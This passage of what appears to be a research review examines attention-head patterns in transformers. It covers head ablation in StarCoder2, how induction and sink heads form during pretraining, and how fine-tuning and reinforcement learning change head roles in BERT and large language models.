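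The evidence from other internal signals is mixed. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task from its vector for the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The ROC-AUC was 0.88, or 0.84 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.66. A signal available this early must partly reflect how hard the task is. The same could be true of StarCoder2's attention patterns, since the hidden code is harder to guess in some files than in others. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) also distinguished passing from failing code using the activations of six diffusion models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text, but this had no consistent advantage over using confidence.

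### Removing the heads that the classifier uses

Katzy and colleagues computed SHAP values to find out which heads the classifier relied on. SHAP values use the Shapley rule to divide each of the classifier's predictions among its inputs, so they measure how much a head matters to the classifier, not to StarCoder2. A few heads had large values, and these heads differed between tasks. The other heads may still carry information, because if two heads always change pattern together, the trees may use only one of them.

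Katzy and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 800 heads, starting with those whose average SHAP value was most positive (linked to correct answers), most negative (linked to errors) or closest to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed random heads. They tested each set on 1,000 gaps that the model had originally filled correctly and 1,000 that it had not, then subtracted the number of correct answers lost from the number of errors fixed.

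Zeroing a few heads with strongly positive or negative values raised accuracy. The best result was a net gain of 271 correct answers out of 2,000, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. This is the 13.6% improvement that the paper reports. For text strings, the largest gain was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model.

In ordinary use the gain could be much smaller, or even a loss, because models are usually right more than half the time, which leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. The paper gives only the net figure, which could come from fixing 400 errors (40%) and spoiling 129 correct answers (about 13%). At those rates, a model that starts with 800 of 1,000 answers right would gain 80 and lose 103. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also tried to correct a code model, and its method fixed 4% of errors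 but spoiled 15% of correct code.

Oddly, removing heads linked to correct answers also helped, probably because the sign of the average means little. One pattern in a head may indicate a correct answer and another an error, and these effects mostly cancel when averaged over all inputs. For line endings, the averages lie roughly between −0.01 and 0.02, while two clusters of the same head can differ by up to about 0.6. The positive and negative sets may both contain heads that the classifier uses a lot.

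Removing more of these heads made accuracy collapse. All of the originally correct answers became wrong, and none of the errors became correct. The table shows roughly how many zeroed heads this took:

| Model | Gap | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (720 heads) | Text strings | 200 | 100 |
| 3 billion (720 heads) | Line endings | 400 | 200 |
| 7 billion (1,152 heads) | Text strings | 200 | 200 |
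| 7 billion (1,152 heads) | Line endings | 400 | 400 |

Zeroing random heads or heads with values near zero reduced accuracy only gradually. Guan and colleagues' experiment on BERT lacked this kind of comparison. Here, it shows that the classifier had picked out heads that matter to the model. However, the random sets did not match the chosen heads' layers, so depth could explain part of the difference.

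### Competing circuits

Katzy and colleagues suggest that a model contains several competing circuits that can fill the same gap. Removing a few heads would settle the competition and improve the answer, while the collapse would come when the last working circuit breaks. They say this needs more research.

Spare circuits alone could explain why removing heads does no harm, but removing them can only help if some heads push the model towards wrong answers. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found such heads in seven language models that had to close the right number of brackets. They calculated which bracket token each head's output favoured. One head in CodeLlama-7B favoured the correct token almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%, so less reliable parts of the model were outweighing that head. When they multiplied the outputs of ten reliable heads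 in GPT-2 XL by at most 2, accuracy on the hardest brackets rose from 0% to about 100%.

Rai and colleagues also found redundant mechanisms. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Both parts of Katzy and colleagues' explanation therefore have some support, but the evidence comes from other models and artificial one-line prompts. Rai and colleagues warn that such prompts may exaggerate the effect.

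For StarCoder2, nobody has identified the competing circuits or shown that the removed heads pushed the model towards wrong answers. The gain for line endings could instead come from the model ending lines more readily in general, which would fix errors here because the right answer is always a line ending. Repeating the intervention in the middle of lines would show whether the model now ends them too early.

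Finding one circuit would not reveal whether there are others. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) illustrates this with a model that has two identical circuits. Either can do the task alone, so the first one found looks like a full explanation. The paper's completeness test removes the same heads from the proposed circuit and from the whole model, then compares the results. If we remove all of the first circuit's heads, the proposed circuit is empty but the model still works, so there must be a second circuit.

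The collapse might come from general damage to the model rather than the loss of a task's last circuit, because zeroing hundreds of heads gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs, or with its output on another input, because both keep the model closer to its normal state. The total failure also points to general damage, since a model that had lost only its ability to choose between "true" and "false" should still be right about half the time by chance. Katzy and colleagues could run each damaged model on the other nine kinds of gap. If the collapse is specific to a task, a model that can no longer complete text strings should still be able to end lines.

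## How pattern groups form during pretraining

Before training, the heads in a layer are almost interchangeable. They have the same structure, their small random weights spread attention nearly evenly, and swapping two of them would not change the model's output. By the end of pretraining, one head may attend to the previous token and another to the first token. To track how heads change, researchers measure every head at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

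### How precisely a head's weights must be set

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) started from a head's weights rather than its attention maps. They measured how precisely the weights must be set for the model to keep its current loss (its average prediction error). The more settings that would do equally well, the simpler the head is in this sense, and the less information its weights contain.

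To define the measure, let $v^*$ be the head's current weights and keep the rest of the model fixed. Let $\mathrm{vol}(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings that raise the loss by less than $t$. The refined local learning coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\mathrm{vol}(t/2)}{\mathrm{vol}(t)}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights to halve the excess loss. Suppose a head has a single weight, and moving it by $w$ raises the loss by $w^2$. Halving the excess loss then shrinks the range of acceptable weights by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss instead rises by $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$. If the weight has no effect, $\lambda = 0$. In a real head with thousands of weights, a larger coefficient roughly means that more of them matter.

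Nobody can compute these volumes for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by sampling. They repeatedly disturbed the head's weights while pulling them back towards $v^*$, and multiplied the average rise in loss by 30. The pull makes the estimate depend on the steepness of the loss too. With their settings, a loss of $w^2$ would give about 0.12 and a loss of $100w^2$ about 0.48, although the true coefficient is 0.5 for both. The method also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads by $\lambda$ more than the estimated values.

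### Four types of head in a small model

Their model has two layers of eight heads, about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward networks. They trained it to predict the next token for about 50,000 steps and sorted its 16 heads into four types:

| Type | Heads | Layer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | First | Attends to the token before |
| Current-token | 1 | First | Attends to the token itself |
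| Induction | 2 | Second | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it |
| Multigram | 11 | Both | Helps to predict common sequences, which may have gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

The first three types have characteristic attention maps, and earlier work provided scores for recognising previous-token and induction heads. For the other heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most. A program checked whether these tokens completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets or a common phrase, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. "Multigram" is partly a leftover class, like the heterogeneous class for BERT, but the researchers examined what its heads do.

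The heads' coefficients start out similar and then diverge. Among the multigram heads, those that have memorised more sequences tend to end with higher coefficients. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, tend to have lower ones.

Wang and colleagues then clustered the heads by their whole curves over training, using k-means and three other algorithms. In the second layer, all four methods separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. Two heads chosen at random from the eight would be the induction heads with a probability of 1 in 28. With more clusters, the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar pairs formed their own group.

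In the first layer, the clusters match the head types less closely than the paper's main text suggests. With two clusters, one multigram head joined the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, different algorithms split off different heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye because silhouette scores and similar measures gave little guidance with only eight curves per layer. The curves separate induction heads well, but they can't fully replace looking at what the heads do.

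Some heads also changed function during training. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token heads were still predicting common phrases. Another first-layer head attended to spaces between words and later became an ordinary multigram head. Classifying heads only in the finished model would not show these earlier roles.

### Measuring the same heads on code

The coefficient depends on the text used to compute the loss, so Wang and colleagues also measured it on computer code. On code, the second-layer multigram heads had much lower values than the induction heads. This was expected, because code repeats names and symbols but contains few ordinary English phrases. The two induction heads had almost equal values on general text, but one was clearly higher on code. Removing that head mainly affected repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, which supports the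 idea that it had specialised. The two heads had also formed several thousand steps apart.

Another version used text predictions from a one-layer model, which can learn only simple sequences. The first-layer multigram heads became less important for these predictions late in training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads had started supporting the second layer instead. They tested this on artificial sentences by disrupting only the information that the first-layer multigram heads pass to one bracket head. Predictions of nested brackets got worse, which is better evidence for cooperation than the curves alone.

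### Induction heads first, sinks later

Larger models have many heads that attend to the first token (sinks), a type missing from Wang and colleagues' list. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks both sinks and induction heads in three models, using about ten published checkpoints of each model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. The middle rows show how many tokens the model had trained on at the first checkpoint that meets the condition.

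| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| At least three strong induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Sinks at the end of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The large gap between the two events shows that they are separate transitions. The gap could be even larger for OLMoE than the table shows, because its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has the induction heads. But "sink" has a broad meaning here. Xu counts a head as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 times as much attention as the average other token. In a 256-token input, a head can meet this threshold with only 11% of its attention on the first token, so many of these heads could be doing something else with the rest.

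No head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint. Sinks first appeared around the middle of the models. The layers just above the first two developed them much later or not at all. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) similarly finds that heads in layer 13 of Pythia-1.4B diverged faster than those in layers 2 and 24, although it compares weights rather than attention maps.

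Xu describes the growth of sinks as sudden in OLMo and gradual in OLMoE. The share of sinks in OLMo rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but these are 147 billion tokens apart. The average rise was therefore 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens, slightly slower than in OLMoE, where the share rose from 3.5% to 42% between 20 and 104 billion tokens. The contrast is clearer on a logarithmic scale, since OLMo's rise took little more than a doubling of the training data and OLMoE's took about a fivefold increase. Checkpoints closer together would be needed to tell whether OLMo's rise was sudden.

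The induction group also changed after it formed. Of the heads in either the first or the final group, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost completely. In contrast, every head that became a strong sink remained one at all later checkpoints.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

Checkpoints of large models are often too far apart to date the first induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens each and saved 30 checkpoints per model. They gave the models random sequences repeated twice and measured how much attention went to the token after the previous occurrence. The point where this attention starts to rise follows a simple formula:

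$$N \approx 573{,}000 \cdot B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

$N$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ the batch size in sequences per update, and $C$ the length of each sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula predicts induction heads after about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 407 million for a batch of 512. With the larger batch, they form after more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Model size made no significant difference, even when models of up to 7 billion parameters were included.

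These times are not comparable with Xu's, because the formula gives the start of the rise, while Xu records when three heads have passed a strict threshold.

The strength of induction heads depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many sequences contained a repeated pair of tokens, keeping batch size and sequence length fixed. With fewer repeats, induction heads were weaker but did not form significantly later. When sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. This experiment shows that repetition contributes to the pattern, which tracking a single training run could not show.

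### How much data heads need to separate

As training proceeds, a model sees more text and goes through more updates, so either could explain why heads specialise. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run and measured how often the best head's strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as a subject to its verb. This accuracy rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, where the loss also changed abruptly.

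To explain this, Catteau and colleagues mathematically analysed a much simpler model that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. In one version, the token carries two signals, one constant and one that randomly switches between positive and negative. Each head has a single learned vector, and the model averages the heads' outputs. Two identical heads can detect the constant signal, but using the switching signal requires different heads, one for each sign, because a head that favours positive values disfavours negative ones.

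With few training examples, the best solution has identical heads. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, the heads become different from one another and the test error starts to fall faster. When signals differ in strength, heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one.

The analysis also found that when the penalty on large weights is small, two heads can become different by fitting accidental features of the training examples, without learning the switching signal. A clustering algorithm could put such heads in different groups, even though the difference doesn't help the model on new inputs.

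### Whether the same heads return

A group would be more informative if it reappeared each time the same model was trained from a new random seed (a different set of starting weights). Wang and colleagues trained their small model three more times. All four types of head appeared in every run, but the number of induction heads was two in half of the four runs and one in the rest. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly worked for the others, though in one run they failed to single out the current-token head. Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads started to form at similar times across three seeds in each of six training settings. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), heads that may help identify the meaning of ambiguous words appeared at similar times in two models of different sizes, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

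Bali and colleagues tested individual heads on a larger scale. They trained 26 variants of GPT-style models, using 50 seeds for each of the smaller variants and five for each 12-layer variant. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of another run. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least consistent across runs.

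A similarity of 0.70 may be less impressive than it sounds. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly and one that attends only to the current token have a similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt, compared with 0.30 on 50 tokens. This probably partly explains why Bali and colleagues saw similarity fall with longer prompts. Several heads can also share the same best match, so a high average does not guarantee that a group reappears at the same size.

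Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made heads in the deeper models more consistent with almost no change in prediction quality. The vectors that the layers pass on were more consistent than the heads under either optimiser. Different sets of heads can therefore produce similar results, which is a reason to expect types of head to recur more reliably than individual heads.

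### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might make heads more alike because the model needs backups for the parts that are switched off. Clark and colleagues suggested this as a cause of redundancy in BERT, and Bian and colleagues tested it. They trained BERT-style models from scratch on Wikipedia text with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, then averaged the distances between all pairs of heads on 1,000 test sentences.

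Measured by distance correlation, which compares whole maps, heads became steadily more redundant as dropout increased. Measured by Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the attention of one token at a time, redundancy rose up to a dropout rate of 0.2, fell over the middle of the range and rose again at the highest rates. So in the middle range, heads differed more in which tokens they attended to, while their attention changed from token to token in more similar ways. The average Jensen-Shannon distance stayed between about 0.56 and 0.61 throughout, so by that measure these changes in redundancy were small.

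Dropout in the layers that combine the heads' outputs had a larger effect than dropout inside the attention heads. At the highest dropout rates, the models may have learned too little for their heads to diverge, which would also look like redundancy. Comparing models with equal prediction loss would help rule this out.

### Appearing at the same time as a gain

Induction heads are the usual example of a group that improves a model when it forms. Xu recounts that work from 2022 found they formed as models suddenly got better at using earlier context. Timing alone cannot show which change caused the other. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the attention pattern did, as expected if the heads caused the gain. But accuracy counts only the model's first choice, and the correct token's average rank improved at about the same time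 as the attention pattern, so the delay is weak evidence about cause.

Removing heads is a better test. Xu zeroed groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on artificial sequences with one repeated pair, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | When induction heads first appeared | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: early induction heads that later became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
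| OLMoE: early induction heads that later lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The early heads clearly contributed when they first appeared. By the end of training, the Pythia heads had become sinks and no longer helped. The strongest early heads in OLMoE had switched to attending to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after it. This is also a step in induction, which explains why removing them still lowered accuracy. The models got only about 4–5% of the sequences right at the end, so a four-point drop eliminates most of their accuracy.

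As with BERT's diagonal heads, these results show what the model relied on at each checkpoint, not whether it could have learned to do without those heads. To test that, researchers would have to block the pattern during training and compare the finished models. Aoyama and colleagues found no steady relationship between when induction heads appeared and the model's final loss, so earlier induction heads are not necessarily better. Xu's evidence on sinks is mostly about timing, and it does not establish whether a model improves because more than half of its heads come to attend to the first token.

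## How fine-tuning changes a head's group

Pretraining can move a head from one group to another, as when early induction heads in Pythia became sinks. Fine-tuning is much shorter, and in BERT it seems to leave most heads in their groups, except near the top of the model. The number of heads that switch depends on how we define the groups in the fine-tuned model.

### Counting the heads that switch

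Suppose we have clustered a pretrained model's heads with k-means and want to know which ones change group during fine-tuning. We can keep the old cluster centres and assign each fine-tuned head to the nearest one, or we can cluster the fine-tuned heads from scratch. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so if we cluster from scratch, we have to match the new clusters to the old ones, for example by choosing the pairing that leaves the most heads in the same group.

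Keeping the old centres fixed and clustering afresh can give different results. Suppose heads are grouped by a single feature, the share of attention that goes to [SEP], with centres at 0.3 and 0.7 and a boundary at 0.5. If fine-tuning lowers every head's share by 0.1, every head that started between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves the vertical group under the fixed centres. A fresh clustering would shift the centres to 0.2 and 0.6 and the boundary to 0.4, so no head would switch groups. Fixed centres are usually better for studying fine-tuning because they show what happened to each head rather than how it compares with the others. They work badly only if fine-tuning creates a new pattern far from all the old centres.

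With either method, a transition table shows the result. The numbers in this one are invented:

| Before fine-tuning | Dense after | Diagonal after | Dense-and-vertical after | Vertical after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 94 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 95 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 5 | 2 | 113 | 10 | 130 |
| Vertical | 0 | 1 | 10 | 43 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 | 54 | 384 |

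After fine-tuning, 39 heads are in a different group, but all four groups are the same size as before, so comparing group sizes would not reveal these changes.

Some of the switches in such a table come from the clustering, not the training. We can roughly estimate how many from Guan and colleagues' stability scores, which they got by refitting k-means on random halves of the data. The scores imply that about 15 of BERT-large's 384 heads have no stable cluster in the pretrained model, compared with 14 in the SQuAD model, 15 in the MRPC model and 22 in the MNLI model. So about 14 to 22 heads could appear to switch even if fine-tuning changed nothing. If we cluster two models separately, both fits add noise, and the pretrained and MNLI models could differ by up to 37 heads from noise alone. The true noise is probably lower, since a fit to all the data should vary less than a fit to half of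 it.

Fixed centres avoid the noise from refitting, but a head close to a boundary can still cross it after a tiny change. In the [SEP] example, a head that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 switches groups, while one that goes from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, so it makes sense to report how far each head moved as well as whether it switched. We could also group the pretrained model's heads twice, using two samples of text, and count the switches between them as a baseline. Only a count well above that baseline after fine-tuning would be evidence that fine-tuning moves heads between groups.

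Even when a head really does switch groups, the task may not be the cause, because training on anything changes a model somewhat. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether attention heads in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, encode the scope of a negation, meaning the words that "not" applies to. They compared fine-tuning on a related task with fine-tuning on a control task, and checked whether the results were consistent across datasets. Only the base-sized models improved compared with the control, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have given the wrong impression of the large ones.

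### Changes near the top of BERT

Guan and colleagues compared pretrained BERT-large with versions fine-tuned on SQuAD, MRPC and MNLI. The groups had a similar distribution over the layers in all four models, and many heads kept their group, but some in the highest layers changed. They do not report how many heads changed group or whether the centres were fixed. "Many" could mean a wide range of numbers, since two unrelated groupings with the sizes found in BERT-large would agree on about 105 of the 384 heads (27%) by chance.

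The comparison may also mix two versions of BERT-large. The SQuAD model was pretrained with whole-word masking, and the paper names no checkpoint for the other three models. If they came from the ordinary version, the fifth head of layer 20 in one of them would have no particular relation to the head in the same position in the SQuAD model, and it would make little sense to ask whether the head had switched groups.

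In the highest layer, the pretrained and SQuAD models have more dense-and-vertical heads than the MRPC and MNLI models. Guan and colleagues attribute this to which final vectors each task uses. Predicting hidden words and finding an answer in a passage both use the vectors of all tokens, while the MRPC and MNLI classifiers use only that of [CLS]. Heads that gather information from the whole input for every token would therefore be more useful in the pretrained and SQuAD models.

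Group switches in a classifier's last layer are hard to interpret. A token's row of attention weights in that layer affects only that token's final vector, so the prediction depends on the [CLS] row alone. Fine-tuning still changes the other rows, because they all come from the same query and key matrices. In a 128-token input, 127 rows have no effect on the prediction, but the distance feature averages over all 128. A last-layer head could therefore switch groups while its contribution to the prediction stays the same, or keep its group while its [CLS] row changes completely.

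Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed each head of BERT-base, without using groups. For each of seven GLUE tasks, they ran the same inputs through the pretrained and the fine-tuned model and computed the cosine similarity between each head's two attention maps. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. The amount of training data doesn't explain this exception, because MNLI has even more than QQP and follows the general pattern.

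Fine-tuning can greatly change a head's attention map without changing its group. If a vertical head moves its stripe from the first [SEP] to the second, the cosine similarity between the maps from before and after fine-tuning falls almost to zero, but the share of attention on [SEP] is the same and the head stays in the vertical group. The large changes in the last two layers therefore don't show how many heads switched groups.

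Kovaleva and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and some attended more to negations on QNLI. The attention to these words was still negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP], so such heads would hardly move in a clustering based on the distance feature.

The best description of what changes comes from Pande and colleagues, who compared average sieve bias scores before and after fine-tuning on four GLUE tasks, separately for the first, middle and last four layers of their BERT-base. Scores in the first eight layers barely changed. In the last four, the delimiter score fell, mainly because the heads attended less to [SEP], while attention to [CLS] stayed about the same. The block score, which measures attention within a token's own sentence, rose. Pande and colleagues connect this to Clark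 and colleagues' idea that heads attend to [SEP] when they have no function to perform, which would mean that fine-tuning gives some inactive heads a function.

Part of the rise in the block score could be automatic, because a head that attends less to [SEP] must attend more to other tokens. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to [SEP] and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the words of two equally long sentences. If the [SEP] share falls to 60%, attention to the token's own sentence doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the head still attends equally to both sentences. But the scores for nearby and grammatically related words would then double too. Pande and colleagues mention a rise only for the block role, which suggests that the heads did come to favour the token's own sentence.

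Heads can keep their roles even when average scores fall. A head whose delimiter score falls from 10 to 7 is still far above the threshold of 3. Pande and colleagues conclude that the number of delimiter heads drops sharply, but the changes they describe are in average scores, and heads in the last three layers of their fine-tuned models often have only the delimiter role.

It is also unclear whether their result agrees with Guan and colleagues'. Less attention to [SEP] should push dense-and-vertical heads towards the dense group. Guan and colleagues found fewer dense-and-vertical heads in the top layers of the MRPC and MNLI models, but do not say which group grew in their place. The two studies agree if it was the dense group and conflict if it was the vertical group. A conflict might arise because one study used BERT-large and the other used a BERT-base that its authors had pretrained.

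### Why the distances between heads barely change

Bian and colleagues' results seem to contradict all this. They computed BERT-base's redundancy matrix, the table of distances between each pair of heads, before and after fine-tuning on CoLA. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entries differed by only 0.035 on average. The matrices before and after fine-tuning were also highly correlated for all eight GLUE tasks and all seven distance measures.

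One reason both results can be true is that the redundancy matrix compares heads with one another, not with their own maps from before fine-tuning. If every head in the last layer moved the same amount of attention from [SEP] to [CLS], each head's map would change a lot, but two heads that were alike before would still be alike. If every head in the model swapped the attention it gives to the two tokens, a row-by-row measure of the difference between heads, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, would not change.

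Averaging also hides changes that affect only a few layers. The last two layers of BERT-base have 24 of its 144 heads, and 31% of all pairs of heads include at least one of them. If the distances for these pairs changed by 0.1 and the rest stayed the same, the average change would be about 0.03, close to what Bian and colleagues found. Their result shows that fine-tuning does not reorganise the whole model, but the last layers could still have changed considerably.

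### A speech model that becomes more diagonal

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing Transformer-Based Self-Supervised Models for Speech Processing*, report that heads in a speech model became more diagonal after what they call fine-tuning. Unlike the BERT studies, they use the term for further training on the original pretraining objective, not on a new task. They repeatedly removed some of the model's heads, each time training the remaining ones for another 25,000 steps.

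Lin and colleagues' measure resembles Yang, Liu and Lee's diagonal score $D$, but it divides each frame's average attention distance by the largest distance possible for that frame. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every frame attends only to itself. The average over all heads was about 0.64 before pruning and rose as pruning removed more heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long recording scores about 0.56, so the average head was only slightly more diagonal than that, although Lin and colleagues call 0.64 high.

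The rise could have occurred because heads changed during the extra training, as Lin and colleagues believe, or because pruning removed the less diagonal heads first, which would raise the average even if no head changed. Tracking the surviving heads through each round would show whether they changed. If they did, they may have been replacing diagonal heads lost to pruning, which would not happen in ordinary fine-tuning.

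### Supervised fine-tuning of large language models

Developers of current language models use two main kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training on prompts paired with expert-written responses. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, guided by a reward. Recent work on both mostly measures how much each head matters, or how much attention goes to a particular part of the input, and rarely sorts heads by the shape of their attention maps.

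Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, studied three models on maths, code and reasoning tasks. They call a head "activated" if it influences the model's output, and measure this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a head is

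$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs. Scaling all of a head's attention weights has the same effect as scaling its output, so, as printed, this is Michel and colleagues' importance score without the absolute value.

The table shows how unevenly the scores are spread across the heads. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all heads have the same score and close to 1 if a single head has nearly all the influence. A high kurtosis means a few heads have extreme scores.

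| Model | Gini before | Gini after | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 95 | 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 0.38 | 241 | 131 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 | 0.38 | 51 | 24 |

Fine-tuning spread influence over more heads in all three models, although a few still dominated. Most of the change came in the first training steps. The scores for different tasks also became less alike, so the models relied on sets of heads that were more specific to each task. All of this can happen without any head changing group. A diagonal head can become more influential while its attention map stays the same, for instance because later layers learn to use its output.

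*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to follow preferences that a user had stated earlier in a conversation, and examined how its attention maps changed. In 100 unseen examples, the share of attention on the stated preference consistently rose, by up to 4.97%, while attention to the rest of the context showed no pattern of change. The model also got better at following preferences. If such a small shift were spread evenly over the model, most heads would stay in their groups. But it could also come from large changes in a few heads, and the overall share isn't enough to tell which happened.

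### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to make smaller changes. According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), it leaves some of a model's parameters unchanged even when it can update all of them. But a head with unchanged weights can still have a different attention map, because changes in earlier layers alter the vectors it receives.

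Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared both kinds of training head by head. They saved a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, every 100 training steps and estimated which heads in each checkpoint belong to the circuit that starts a reasoned answer to a contest problem. Heads in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's count as new. Heads are therefore grouped here by circuit membership rather than by the shape of their attention maps.

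Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads to the circuit. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. The researchers then used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. It added only a few heads at a time, and many later dropped out. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and keeps those that increase the reward.

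The layers where supervised fine-tuning added new heads differed between models. In Qwen, they were mostly the middle and late layers, as we might expect from BERT. In Llama-3.2-1B, they were the early and middle layers, where GRPO also added many heads after step 500. Fine-tuning therefore does not always change the top layers.

Some of the movement of heads into and out of the circuit under GRPO could be noise. The method keeps only the highest-ranked connections between parts of the model, so a very small change can add or remove a head close to the cutoff, just as it can move a head at the boundary between two clusters from one to the other. Recomputing the circuit of a single checkpoint with different prompts would show how many heads enter and leave without any training.

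*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to linking an attention pattern to an effect of training. Some models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and an empty reasoning section in the prompt switches the reasoning off. In the original models, about 90% of heads give this empty section less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model give it at least 10%. The paper then tests single heads by patching, which copies a head's activity from one version of a model into the other. The change from reinforcement learning passes through the heads that already attended to the empty section. In this case, training seems to have used an existing group of heads instead of creating a new one.

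For models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning increases attention from the written reasoning to the image. The increase appears in the middle and late layers with several training recipes, while the early layers hardly change. The measure averages over all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't show whether a few heads switched to the image or all of them shifted slightly.

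### Whether a switch improves accuracy

No study discussed here shows that accuracy rose because a head moved from one pattern group to another. Kovaleva and colleagues come close to claiming this. Fine-tuned BERT scored 35.9 points higher on average than pretrained BERT, and they attribute the gain to features in the last two layers because those layers changed most. But the pretrained model had no trained classifier. Its F1 on MRPC and QQP was zero, meaning it correctly identified no matching pairs. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the classifier. Training only the classifier, with BERT frozen, would show how much of the gain could be due to changes in the attention heads.

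Zhao and colleagues report that larger changes in their head scores accompany larger improvements in performance. Their main example is OPT-6.7B, which changed more than the two stronger models on most tasks. A weak model has more to learn, which would produce both larger changes and larger gains even if the heads were not responsible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in detail how individual heads affect performance.

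Head scores can also help select training examples. When Llama2-7B was trained on 300 examples whose head scores resembled those of a target subject, such as physics, its accuracy averaged 40.5% over four science and maths subjects. Training on 300 random examples from unrelated subjects gave 37.6%. The scores evidently contain information about the task, but choosing examples by topic might have worked just as well.

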